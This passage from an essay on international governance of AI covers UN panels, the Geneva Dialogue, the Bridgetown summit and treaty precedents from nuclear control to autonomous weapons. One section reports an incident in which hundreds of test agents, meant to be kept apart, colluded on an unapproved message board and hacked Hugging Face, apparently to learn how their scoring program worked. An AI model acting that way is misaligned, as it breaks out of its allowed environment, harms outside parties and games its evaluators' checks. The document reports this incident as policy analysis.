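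In its Seoul Declaration of 2024, the Council of Presidents of the General Assembly called for a panel of AGI experts to draft a framework for the Assembly to consider (quoted in dw2, 2025, *Governance of the transition to AGI*). The Council consists of all the Assembly's former presidents and has no part in making decisions.

This AGI panel published its report in May 2025. Jerome Glenn, the head of the Millennium Project, chaired the panel, and its members included Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and the Chinese policy scholar Lan Xue. The Millennium Project's *High-Level AGI Expert Panel makes recommendations for the United Nations* (2025) summarises the main argument that AGI could arrive within the decade and that its risks include a loss of human control.

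Glenn (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, reproduces the report's list of risks, which includes new weapons of mass destruction, attacks on power grids and hospitals, extreme concentration of power, and a permanent loss of reliable human oversight. The report says leading developers have no viable proposal for preventing these risks with high confidence. It also lists benefits people would miss if they managed AGI badly, such as cures for disease and an end to poverty.

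The panel wanted a special session of the General Assembly to discuss four proposals: an observatory to track AGI research and give early warning, an international system to certify AGI as secure and trustworthy, a framework convention, and a feasibility study for a UN agency. Even these experts did not ask states to found an agency straight away. They thought managing AGI would be much more complex than managing nuclear technology.

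Glenn argued for the plan in the Club of Rome's *Urgency of creating governance of Artificial General Intelligence* (2025). He wrote that both sides in the Cold War agreed to manage the arms race because they feared an uncontrolled one, and that a shared fear of an uncontrolled AGI race should have the same effect. The argument depends on governments sharing that fear, but in 2025 most of those that spoke about AI at the General Assembly were more worried about being left out.

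Little has come of the proposals. The panel submitted its report to the Assembly's President, and supporters translated it into several languages. Three months later states adopted resolution 79/325, which does not mention AGI. In November 2025 Glenn, the panel's chair, was still calling for the special session, and in May 2026 he included it in a list of ideas "for discussion" when he briefed the Council. The list also included a draft resolution to set up a "Committee of the Willing" that would prepare the feasibility study the panel had requested a year earlier.

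One reason for the lack of progress is procedural. Under the UN Charter, the Secretary-General calls a special session at the request of the Security Council or a majority of member states, which means at least 97 governments. Former presidents and expert panels cannot request one.

Bengio later became co-chair of the UN's Scientific Panel, which gave the AGI experts a link to an official body. But according to Glenn, Bengio regretted that the Panel had no working group on AGI. He said members worried more about current harms, inequality and the concentration of power, and that both academics and people linked to industry resisted discussing more hypothetical dangers. He apparently expected the Panel to mention deception by AI but not the loss of control that might follow. These remarks are second-hand, and the Panel's report, published soon afterwards, did discuss control.

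### The American objection

The United States had once led the UN's work on AI. In March 2024, under President Biden, it won the General Assembly's support for a resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, and China followed with one on helping countries build AI capacity. The Trump administration also let resolution 79/325 pass without a vote in August 2025, although it was willing to object to another measure that day. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, the United States demanded a vote on cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, and was the only country to vote against.

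Four weeks later Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, told the Security Council that the United States totally rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". American officials also objected to the new Panel, although it had no means of controlling anything.

In February 2026, the General Assembly met to appoint the 40 experts whom Guterres had recommended for the Panel, and the United States requested a recorded vote. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026) reports that the US representative called the Panel and the Dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She said the UN should concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid instead of trying to "regulate or stifle" technologies that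 would decide economic and strategic competition.

The Assembly appointed the experts by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine supported the Panel but objected to Russia's nominee, saying he helped manage a leading Russian state-owned bank. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China, according to WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026).

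The vote shows that the United States was isolated, although 72 of the 193 members did not vote. It is weaker evidence that the majority could create a more powerful institution. The Assembly could appoint the experts over American objections because their work requires nothing of the United States. A vote to inspect American data centres might win just as large a majority, but the United States would have no legal duty to let the inspectors in.

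### The Panel's first report

The Panel published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, less than five months after its members took office. A full report is due in 2027. The preliminary report focuses on a version of the Collingridge dilemma, in which clear evidence about AI may arrive too late for policymakers to act on it. When the United Nations announced the report, it warned that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities.

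According to UN News' summary of the findings, *‘The science is here’*, scientists cannot guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions, and there is growing evidence that they sometimes already do not. Scientists also lack reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems. Bengio said that science cannot currently rule out catastrophic harm as capabilities increase, whether from AI itself or from malicious people using it.

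These findings come close to the first event that the Advisory Body thought might justify an agency, the prospect of AI that people cannot control. They do not show that such a system is likely, since a risk can be small even when engineers cannot guarantee safety, as with many ordinary machines. But no UN body is responsible for deciding whether the risk has grown large enough to justify an agency, and the Panel is not allowed to advise states to create one.

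On governance, the Panel found dozens of instruments already in use for building ethics and human rights into AI. They are fragmented, many come from a few corporations, and people rarely measure whether they work. The Panel saw practical next steps but thought that each would need sustained spending on governments' capacity to evaluate and deploy AI. Supporters of a new agency can argue from this finding that a central body might reduce the fragmentation, while opponents can argue that governments could first check which existing instruments do any good.

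Guterres drew a firmer conclusion than the Panel could, telling governments "Do not wait" in the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026). He argued that if AI kept advancing without common rules, governments and the public would lose influence over the outcome.

### The Geneva Dialogue

The first Global Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, just before a larger UN fair and conference on uses of AI. Every member state could attend, and 163 countries sent delegations. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*, reports more than 3,000 participants in all.

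Guterres later claimed that 111 of the countries taking part had never joined any discussion on AI before, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). Taken literally, this is an exaggeration, because every member of UNESCO had already adopted its recommendation on AI ethics. But many of them had been absent from the smaller meetings where richer states discussed AI safety.

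In *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*, Guterres set out four priorities: safety, red lines, capacity and transparency. On safety, he asked for common baselines for frontier systems and common ways to evaluate and verify their risks. His red lines would keep people responsible for important decisions in courts, hospitals and policing. He also repeated his call for a ban on autonomous weapons, although the Dialogue covers only civilian AI.

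His most detailed request was for a pledge on child safety. Companies would test any AI system that children can access, accept independent oversight of it, prevent it from generating sexual images of children, and make it connect a child in crisis to human help. Two weeks earlier, he had asked companies to disclose their AI systems' carbon emissions and use of water and land, and to run every data centre on renewable energy by 2030. Companies could adopt both sets of commitments without a treaty, but they could also ignore them.

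By the Geneva meeting, more than 20 states had nominated centres for a network to exchange AI skills and expertise, one of the Advisory Body's ideas for poorer countries. The global fund, another of those ideas, was progressing more slowly. Guterres promised in September 2025 to begin consultations on it soon and said in July 2026 that he would shortly submit recommendations, but in November it was still a proposal. The UN had no exact equivalent of the proposed Secretariat office. Two existing agencies, UNESCO and the International Telecommunication Union, coordinated the staff who supported the Dialogue, and the UN's technology office worked with them.

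IISD (2026), a policy institute that follows UN negotiations, reports that participants stressed science-based collaboration as a way to address trust, equity and access. The Dialogue produced no binding commitments, but it was not designed to. It could still prove useful if annual meetings help governments understand each other's rules better.

### The Security Council and the Bridgetown summit

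At the UN General Assembly's annual high-level week in September 2026, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, compared with three in 2017. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, briefed the Security Council on 23 September, the Associated Press reported. Amodei had just called for developers to slow down until safety work and independent oversight could catch up, and Altman had supported the idea.

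A briefing does not oblige the Council to act. Tony Oweke, who helped negotiate the Panel and the Dialogue as an adviser to Kenya's UN mission, told Stokel-Walker that the companies' change of tone would probably make no material difference at the UN in the short run. States had already settled the structure of its AI work, and he expected no opportunity to strengthen it until the review in 2027 or 2028. He also complained that technology companies kept asking governments to act together on AI safety but had not meaningfully taken part in the UN's discussions of it. Nighat Dad, who served on the Advisory Body, said the power to slow AI development lay with "a handful of AI companies and the few governments that host them".

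Guterres made another attempt on 23 November, at a special summit on AI safety that the UN and Barbados held in Bridgetown. He called on states to begin discussing a multilateral framework for managing AI risks. It would include:

- shared safety measures;
- common approaches to testing;
- clear standards and safeguards;
- basic requirements for transparency;
- independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models;
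- help for every country to put these into practice.

Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that Guterres wanted states to develop the framework within a year and asked for more openness about serious incidents and near misses. The Advisory Body had wanted states to share information about incidents at the Dialogue, but states left the idea out of resolution 79/325. Friederike Schüür of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, had told Stokel-Walker in September that detecting and sharing incidents was where international action might actually be achievable.

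The list, especially the independent oversight of advanced models, sounds more ambitious than anything states have adopted at the UN. But Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, said before the summit, "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation." In Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026), he describes it as a framework that countries could use to build their own AI safety systems. Independent oversight would then depend mostly on national bodies, and many countries may be unable to provide it. According to Gill, low-income countries have only six incident response teams between them, while high-income countries have 500.

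The summit's organisers planned no negotiated outcome. They expected about 150 participants, in person and online, including a senior American diplomat and Chinese experts. The summit issued a Bridgetown Call to Action urging governments, companies, banks and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the global South. Participants also proposed regional pools of AI chips that would give every country a basic level of computing power, and called for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control.

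Some of these participants were building on agreements that states had made outside the UN. For example, 32 states had signed a call by Norway and Finland for control of frontier models. The Bridgetown summit may therefore have mattered more for gathering support than for producing new commitments.

### What other governments want

European governments have mostly asked for the Panel to be independent. When states adopted resolution 79/325, Denmark said on behalf of the European Union that the agreement "sends a strong signal to the world" that the UN remains relevant. In February 2026 Cyprus, also speaking for the EU, asked the Panel's members to protect their scientific independence. Britain wanted them to publish their rules for writing reports, using evidence and handling disagreements.

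China supports the UN's bodies but emphasises development. Its representative urged the Panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue" and to reflect the experience of countries at different stages of development. This position appeals to many poorer states, and China gives up little by taking it, because neither the Panel nor the Dialogue can examine a Chinese model or data centre without China's agreement.

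The Group of 77, a large coalition of developing countries that usually speaks jointly with China, wants influence as well as technology. In August 2025 Iraq said on the group's behalf that "full inclusion of developing countries in shaping the future of AI governance" was essential. Iraq said the group had shown "considerable flexibility" in the negotiations, but warned others not to mistake this for a compromise on the group's main priorities. Six months later Uruguay, also speaking for the group, regretted that anyone had asked for a vote on the experts.

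Small states also worry that they will buy AI they cannot control. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, told an interviewer in Bridgetown that her government should be able to cut off access to a company's models in an emergency, and that this power "has to be a condition of the sale". She also thought an AI company should pay if one of its agents hacked a bank in Barbados. France's President Macron similarly suggested requiring companies to accept agreed security principles before they could sell their products. A small country has limited bargaining power on its own, but if many imposed the same condition, companies would have more reason to meet it.

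In their statements on the resolution or the Panel, none of these governments asked for an agency to inspect AI. That demand has come mainly from scientists, campaigners, former officials and some AI companies. This helps explain why the proposals for the strongest powers have disappeared without any government voting them down.

### Dropped proposals and the next Secretary-General

The Advisory Body dropped the idea of an immediate agency before states had to consider it, citing a general lack of appetite without naming any country. States then made the Dialogue less frequent, left out incident sharing and excluded military AI, but the published drafts do not show who insisted on these changes. Too few governments have requested the special session on AGI for it to be held. Among named countries, the United States objected most clearly, but its objections were to the Panel and the Dialogue,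 which both survived.

American opposition is therefore at most part of the reason the UN has no agency for AI. The Advisory Body reported little interest in creating one in 2024, when the American government was still promoting AI resolutions at the UN. American opposition has probably made an agency less likely since then, but other governments would also need to want one and pay for it.

Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his successor will have to pursue the framework he proposed in Bridgetown. Four candidates took part in public hearings in April. On 11 November, Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026), in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, treated the choice as still open and wanted the winner to build on the Panel's report and Guterres's initiatives. The General Assembly appoints the Secretary-General on the Security Council's recommendation,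 and any of the Council's five permanent members, including the United States and China, can veto a candidate.

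## Can states agree before a technology is in use?

Governments have tried before to agree on limits for new technologies. In 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, they discussed how to control atomic energy. In 1995 they banned blinding lasers before any army had regularly used them in battle. They have discussed autonomous weapons since 2013 and made their latest decision in November 2026. All three cases mainly concern weapons. AI has many more civilian uses, so states would lose more by restricting it, but they would also gain more from an institution that helped them use it.

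### The Baruch Plan

In its first resolution, in January 1946, the UN General Assembly set up a commission to propose ways of controlling atomic energy. To prepare the American position, Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, turned to a group of consultants under David Lilienthal, the head of a public electricity agency. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer supplied much of the technical reasoning. The government published their work, usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, that March.

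The consultants thought inspection alone would fail. A plant that makes fuel for power stations can also make material for bombs, so inspectors would have to catch small diversions by people who knew the plant far better than they did. The report therefore proposed that an international authority control the world's uranium and run every plant that could make bomb material. Countries could do less dangerous work, such as medical research, under licence. This would make inspection simpler, because any enrichment plant in national hands would be illegal, whatever its stated purpose. The authority would also spread its plants among countries, so that if one country seized those on its territory, the others would have some warning and plants of their own. MIRI's draft agreement applies similar logic to AI by banning large clusters of chips outside monitored facilities.

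President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the plan. Baruch's version, presented on 14 June 1946, kept international control of the dangerous activities and added sure penalties for violators. No permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to escape them. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had only after the control system was working.

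Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. States would first sign a convention banning the production and use of atomic weapons, and would destroy existing bombs within three months of its taking effect. They would arrange enforcement afterward, and the veto would stay. Each plan required the other side to take the first risk. The Soviet Union, under Baruch's plan, would open its territory to outsiders and give up its bomb project while the Americans still had bombs. Gromyko's plan required the Americans to destroy their bombs with no way to check that nobody else was making any.

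On 30 December the commission approved a report based on the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But the majority could not make the Soviet Union join, and the talks continued without agreement. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949.

In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe (2021) study efforts to control nuclear weapons between 1944 and 1951 for lessons about other powerful technologies. They find that radical schemes for international control can win broad support when a technology threatens everyone, but that this support may be tenuous and cynical. A government can back a generous plan because it expects its rival to refuse, for example. They also think secrecy can do harm, and they find that policymaking was closer to muddling through than to grand strategy. Events outside the United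 Nations Atomic Energy Commission made trust harder. Stalin had ordered an urgent bomb project in August 1945, news of a Soviet spy ring in Canada broke in February 1946, and the United States tested two bombs in the Pacific that July, while the commission was meeting.

Whether this counts as a failure of early agreement is debatable. The negotiators were early in that only one state had the bomb and nobody had a nuclear power station. But everyone knew who had won the race, so the veil of uncertainty had gone. In 1944, the physicist Niels Bohr had urged Roosevelt and Churchill to approach Moscow before the bomb existed, but they chose secrecy. Unlike the bomb project, companies' efforts to build more capable AI are public knowledge, so governments could in principle start the conversation that Bohr wanted.

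The IAEA came eleven years after Baruch's speech. President Eisenhower proposed an atomic agency in December 1953, states agreed on its statute in October 1956, and the statute took effect in July 1957. By then the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain all had nuclear weapons. The agency helped countries use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes and checked that they did not turn that help to military ends. States that wanted reactors had a reason to join, and states that had bombs gave up almost nothing. Builders of AI institutions may be encouraged that access to technology gave states a reason to join, since many poorer countries want access to AI in much the same way. It is less encouraging that the agency did not own mines or run enrichment plants, powers that Acheson and Lilienthal had thought essential.

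### Blinding lasers

Armies were already using lasers to measure distances and guide bombs when Sweden and Switzerland raised concerns in 1986 about lasers built to blind people. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, later brought experts together to study the issue. On 13 October 1995, states adopted a ban as a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. The protocol forbids the use and transfer of laser weapons specifically designed to blind people permanently.

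The CCW's members decide by consensus, so any one of them could have blocked the protocol. They agreed partly because they gave up little. The ban still lets armies use lasers for measuring, guiding and attacking sensors, even if these occasionally blind someone by accident. Another reason was that negotiators could define the forbidden weapon by a single effect that most people find repugnant. The United States, which had been developing such lasers, dropped its opposition only weeks before the end of the conference. It had reason to worry that its own soldiers could be blinded, because a Chinese company was already offering a portable laser weapon for export.

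The laser ban is the best of these precedents for agreeing early, but its protocol set a rule without creating an institution, and it provided for no inspectors or staff. The ban may have lasted because few armies wanted the weapon much. If so, it offers little guidance on technologies that armies and companies want a great deal.

Some uses of AI might be narrow enough for a similar ban. Chesterman reports that, according to Maas, red lines have historically worked better than bans on techniques, and that a red line against military AI in nuclear command and control appears to be gaining support. A leading state could accept that line and keep developing AI for almost everything else.

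### Thirteen years of talks on autonomous weapons

People also call autonomous weapons "killer robots", although many look like ordinary drones or missiles. According to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), the person who activates one may not know which target it will hit, or when and where. A military drone is not autonomous if a remote operator chooses each target, and some autonomous weapons do not use AI.

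In 2013 a UN special rapporteur, Christof Heyns, called for a moratorium on robotic and AI weapons. The same year, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the CCW's members asked their chair to convene an informal meeting of experts. Experts met in 2014, 2015 and 2016, and a formal Group of Governmental Experts has met since 2017. The members have changed the experts' mandate in small steps.

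| Decision | What the experts had to do |
|---|---|
| 2013 | Discuss the questions the technology raises |
| 2021 | Consider proposals and elaborate "possible measures" |
| 2023 | Formulate elements of an instrument, without deciding its legal nature |
| 2026 | Develop an instrument within two years and recommend its legal nature |

Chesterman blames much of the delay on disputes over how to define a lethal autonomous weapon and "meaningful human control". He also observes that states have tended to become less willing to make even non-binding commitments as they become more able to deploy such weapons. This is to be expected once the veil of uncertainty is gone, because states with advanced programmes already know that they would lose more from a ban than other states would.

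The ICRC called the 2021 decision a missed opportunity. In October 2023 its president and Guterres jointly urged states to act faster. They called on states to conclude negotiations on a binding instrument by the end of 2026, according to UNODA's *Briefing by the Chair of the CCW GGE on LAWS*. The following month the CCW's members gave the experts the same deadline, but only for a report. The group would meet for ten days a year and adopt its report by consensus, according to *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* (2023) by Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty. The Dutch government's *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, a briefing by the group's chair, mentions a request to finish before the end of 2025 if possible. The group adopted its report on 4 September 2026.

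Supporters of a treaty had meanwhile gone to the General Assembly, where no state has a veto. In December 2023 the Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. A year later it adopted another by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions, and arranged consultations in New York open to states outside the CCW. Anews reports that in October 2026, 163 states, about 84 per cent of UN members, backed a resolution calling for the negotiation of an instrument. That vote took place in the Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament. But Assembly resolutions of this kind are not binding, and the same states still needed unanimity in Geneva.

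### The November 2026 conference

The CCW holds a review conference every five years, and the seventh opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Beforehand, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that members start negotiating rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control. The United States instead proposed non-binding guidelines, which would have taken five years to write under its plan, according to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*.

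Because the conference worked by consensus, Russia was able to block its agenda alone on the first day. Russia demanded that observers, who include humanitarian groups, speak only at the end of the session. No other state supported the demand, but Russia's objection kept the conference from adopting its agenda, and the session adjourned. On the last scheduled day, Russia repeatedly raised objections and proposed minor amendments, according to The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026). By then delegates were working from a draft that left out any immediate commitment to binding rules. They reached agreement in the early hours of Saturday.

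The decision gives the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should become a binding protocol. Whether to make it binding is the most contentious question, and the experts also work by consensus.

Opposition from Russia, the United States and Israel was the main reason states did not agree to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, according to ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026). The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that Russia, like the United States and other leading developers, wants fewer restrictions on developing the weapons. A campaigner from the Future of Life Institute said the states blocking a treaty were serving "tech bosses and arms profiteers". That may be partly true, but a government that expects to fight with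 these weapons has its own reasons to oppose a treaty. Opponents can also point out that the laws of war already apply to autonomous weapons. A treaty would also be hard to verify, because a software update could make a remotely controlled drone autonomous.

Many states supported a treaty, but fewer backed the more specific demands. In New York, 163 states wanted negotiations. Around 100 favoured binding rules at the Geneva conference, though only 128 states belong to the CCW. IBTimes UK cites a report that at least 50 wanted a strict timetable. These figures are only roughly comparable, since reporters and campaigners may have counted the groups differently, but they suggest that states would have had much left to settle even without the three main opponents.

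Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said that a binding instrument was still possible. The Swiss chair, Julien Thöni, said it showed that diplomacy could still produce results in a deeply divided world. The Swiss foreign ministry called it "a significant step forward" in a statement reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026).

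The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had failed to agree on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate" for a binding instrument. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate watered down. Max Tegmark complained that states had agreed to keep talking "for the 14th year". Magnus Løvold of the Lex International Fund, which supports work on international law, said the draft seemed designed to keep the talks trapped in a dysfunctional process. News reports differed on the outcome, with ABC Color writing that the members had decided to open formal negotiations, which the ICRC said they had failed to do.

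Those who read the new mandate favourably are right that its wording is stronger. The 2021 mandate, reprinted in UN (2022), also told the experts to "elaborate", but only possible measures. They now have to develop an instrument, starting from elements that every member has accepted. In August the ICRC judged a draft of these elements a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. But the critics are right that the states that refused a binding treaty in 2026 can use their veto to refuse it again in 2028. Nothing in the mandate gives them a new reason to agree. They might change their minds if they came to fear other countries' autonomous weapons more than they valued their own, as the United States apparently did with lasers.

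Some campaigners want to move negotiations on autonomous weapons out of the CCW. Supporters of bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions took this route and obtained treaties in 1997 and 2008, but the United States, Russia and China joined neither. A treaty on autonomous weapons negotiated this way might also come quickly and bind many states, but not those with the most advanced weapons.

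### Whether the weapons arrived first

When talks on autonomous weapons began, supporters could fairly call them preventive. By August 2026, the ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) described the weapons as "already a reality". But IBTimes UK cites experts who see no evidence yet that anyone has used fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Los Angeles Times reports activists' claims that drones able to strike independently have appeared in some conflicts, though not widely.

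Part of this disagreement is about definitions. Some air-defence systems can select and attack incoming missiles by themselves, and armies rarely publish how much an operator decided in a given strike. AI-assisted weapons have been used in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East, but a person may still have approved each attack. It may therefore never be clear when the chance to agree before use ended, and negotiators who expect an obvious deadline could miss it.

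Weapons, like products, can become entrenched through use, because use changes what governments will condemn. Chesterman notes that many governments quietly tolerated Ukraine's use of such weapons because they sympathised with its fight against Russia. A state that has accepted a friendly country's use of a weapon will find it harder to call that weapon unacceptable later.

Under the same treaty, which requires consensus, states banned blinding lasers but have since discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade without agreeing on a ban. The consensus rule therefore can't fully explain the lack of a ban. Autonomy is useful for many military tasks, several powerful states have invested in it, and its definition is disputed. In all these respects, frontier AI is more like autonomy than like a laser.

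### How much AI changes while states negotiate

Guterres convened the Advisory Body in October 2023, and the Scientific Panel published its first report in July 2026, roughly 33 months later. The experts wrote the report in less than five months, so most of the delay came before the Panel had any members. Negotiators might have avoided much of that delay if they had had a text ready in advance.

One way to compare this with the speed of AI progress is to look at the length of tasks AI systems can complete. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, times skilled people on a set of tasks, most of them in software, and then gives AI systems the same tasks. Systems usually succeed less often on tasks that take people longer. METR fits a curve to the results to estimate each system's "50 per cent time horizon". A system with a horizon of one hour would be expected to complete about half of the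 tasks that take a skilled person an hour.

If the horizon doubles every *d* months, it grows over 33 months by a factor of

2^(33/*d*).

METR's data for 2019 to 2025 gave a doubling time of about 7 months, which would mean nearly five doublings, or about 26-fold growth, while the UN was setting up the Panel. The UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic have more recently estimated about 4 months, which would mean just over eight doublings, or about 300-fold growth. These results are sensitive to small changes, since counting the exact days from 26 October 2023 to 1 July 2026 shortens the period by less than a month but reduces the higher figure to about 265-fold.

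Measurements suggest that the higher figure is closer. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives a time horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which came out in March 2023 and was still among the best models that October. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) gives at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which is at least 270 times as long.

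However, the measure has become unreliable for the best systems. METR has too few very long tasks to tell how far a new model's horizon exceeds 16 hours. In March 2026 it also corrected its method, which cut the values for some recent models by up to 20 per cent. Even an accurate horizon would be of limited use to a regulator, because METR's tasks are tidier than most real work, a success rate of one half is too low for many jobs, and a system that can work for longer is not necessarily more dangerous in proportion. The Panel therefore did not necessarily face a problem 300 times harder than the one the Advisory Body had studied.

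The comparison is still useful because a factor of 26 is also large. On either estimate, if an institution were designed around the abilities of existing systems, AI systems would be very different by the time it opened. This is a bigger problem for a treaty that lists dangerous abilities than for a panel that reviews new evidence every year.

Some governments moved faster than the UN. After the summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, Chesterman recalls, countries on several continents launched AI safety institutes. Two years later the British and American institutes, the most prominent of them, had new names, and the 2025 summit had replaced "AI Safety" with "AI Action". Because governments didn't need anyone else's consent, they could quickly set up these institutes and easily change their purpose.

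### Whether "before" has already passed

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, some of OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, without anyone telling them to. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills in what it believed was an isolated environment. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI concluded that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

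METR investigated and published its findings that August in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers.

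OpenAI could still stop the agents once it knew what they were doing, so the attack doesn't prove that AI has escaped human control for good. Nor was it a bid for power. But identifying the agents took about a week, which would be a long time if they were attacking a hospital or a power grid. The attack also came ten days after the Scientific Panel's report, and no UN body had the authority to investigate the attack. It is now too late for states to found an institution before AI agents first act together against outsiders. According to ABC Color, the ICRC said in November that AI systems were showing they could act beyond the control of the people who develop, test or use them, and that this made rules on autonomous weapons more urgent.

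States may still have time to agree before much more capable AI systems arrive, but forecasts of their arrival differ by decades. According to The Decoder, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated in May 2026 that there was a roughly 60 per cent chance that an AI system would build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028. His company benefits if investors expect rapid progress, though this doesn't show that his forecast is wrong.

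In July 2026, the central estimate on Metaculus, a website where volunteers make forecasts, was August 2028 for a "weakly general" AI, which has to pass a short list of tests, and October 2032 for a more demanding version. The Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts when AI would outperform nearly all professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median of 2050, assuming such AI arrives before 2100. Forecasters with strong records on other questions gave 2047. The institute has said that recent test results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress.

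Suppose states began to set up a new institution in December 2026. It would be working in September 2029 if they took as long as the UN took to produce the Panel's first report, or in January 2038 if they took as long as states took to get from Baruch's speech to the founding of the IAEA.

| Forecast | Institution ready in September 2029 | Institution ready in January 2038 |
|---|---|---|
| AI builds its own successor (Clark, 60% by the end of 2028) | Probably too late | Probably too late |
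| Weakly general AI (Metaculus, August 2028) | Too late | Too late |
| General AI (Metaculus, October 2032) | In time | Too late |
| AI that outperforms nearly all professionals (experts, 2050) | In time | In time |

Waiting is riskier than it looks from the table. The event has a roughly even chance of coming before the median forecast date, so an institution ready just before that date would still be late almost half the time. The forecasts also describe different events, and none of them is about when AI becomes too dangerous for existing rules. The institution that could be ready by 2029 is a panel without powers, which is the kind states have recently managed to create. For an inspectorate, the longer history is probably the better guide, unless something frightens governments into moving faster.

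### Whether states need a crisis

Chesterman's claim that major change in global institutions requires a crisis has a serious exception, which he acknowledges. In 1974 two chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer that protects people from ultraviolet light. In March 1985 states agreed on a framework convention that set no limits on CFCs. Two months later British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. In September 1987, before scientists had settled the cause of the hole, states adopted the Montreal Protocol and promised to halve their use of the main CFCs. They later strengthened this to a complete phase-out. Chesterman calls the protocol arguably the most successful environmental agreement in history.

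The protocol followed the framework convention by only 30 months, slightly less time than the UN took to get from the Advisory Body to the Panel's first report. A clear and alarming warning was enough to bring states to agreement before anyone had suffered a disaster comparable to a world war.

The negotiators had some advantages that AI negotiators may lack. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs. The largest, DuPont, began supporting international limits in 1986 and could expect to sell substitutes, making it a good example of Yandle's bootleggers. A few companies also develop frontier AI, but none has a substitute that would satisfy customers who want a more capable system. Governments also did not expect CFCs to decide the next war.

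The Montreal Protocol is also poor evidence that states can agree before a technology is in use, because people had already been using CFCs for about half a century. States still prevented most of the harm. That may be a more realistic aim for AI too than agreeing before use, though not for a sudden loss of control.

The history of chemical weapons shows that an early agreement can also fail. In 1899 several powers, including Germany, promised not to use projectiles whose sole object was to spread asphyxiating gas. At Ypres in April 1915 the German army released chlorine from cylinders, which were not projectiles. No institution had the job of closing this gap in the wording or checking what armies were preparing. Chesterman traces the modern taboo against chemical weapons to the trenches of the First World War. States banned the use of these weapons more broadly in 1925 and created a permanent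 body of inspectors only in 1997.

The Hugging Face attack could serve as a warning like the ozone hole, since it was alarming and did limited damage. But British scientists discovered the ozone hole with their own instruments, and others could check the finding by satellite. OpenAI held most of the records of what the agents did at Hugging Face, and outside investigators needed its cooperation to study them. The next warning may come from a company less willing to share its records.

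## Can rules be written for systems nobody has seen?

Even if states agree in time, the institution they create will have to write rules for AI systems that nobody has built or tested. Its founders will have to decide what the rules cover, when duties begin, how inspectors check compliance, and how members correct a rule that turns out to be wrong.

### Two blueprints

Ho and colleagues, some of whom worked at Google DeepMind or OpenAI, described four possible bodies in 2023 and admitted serious limits for each.

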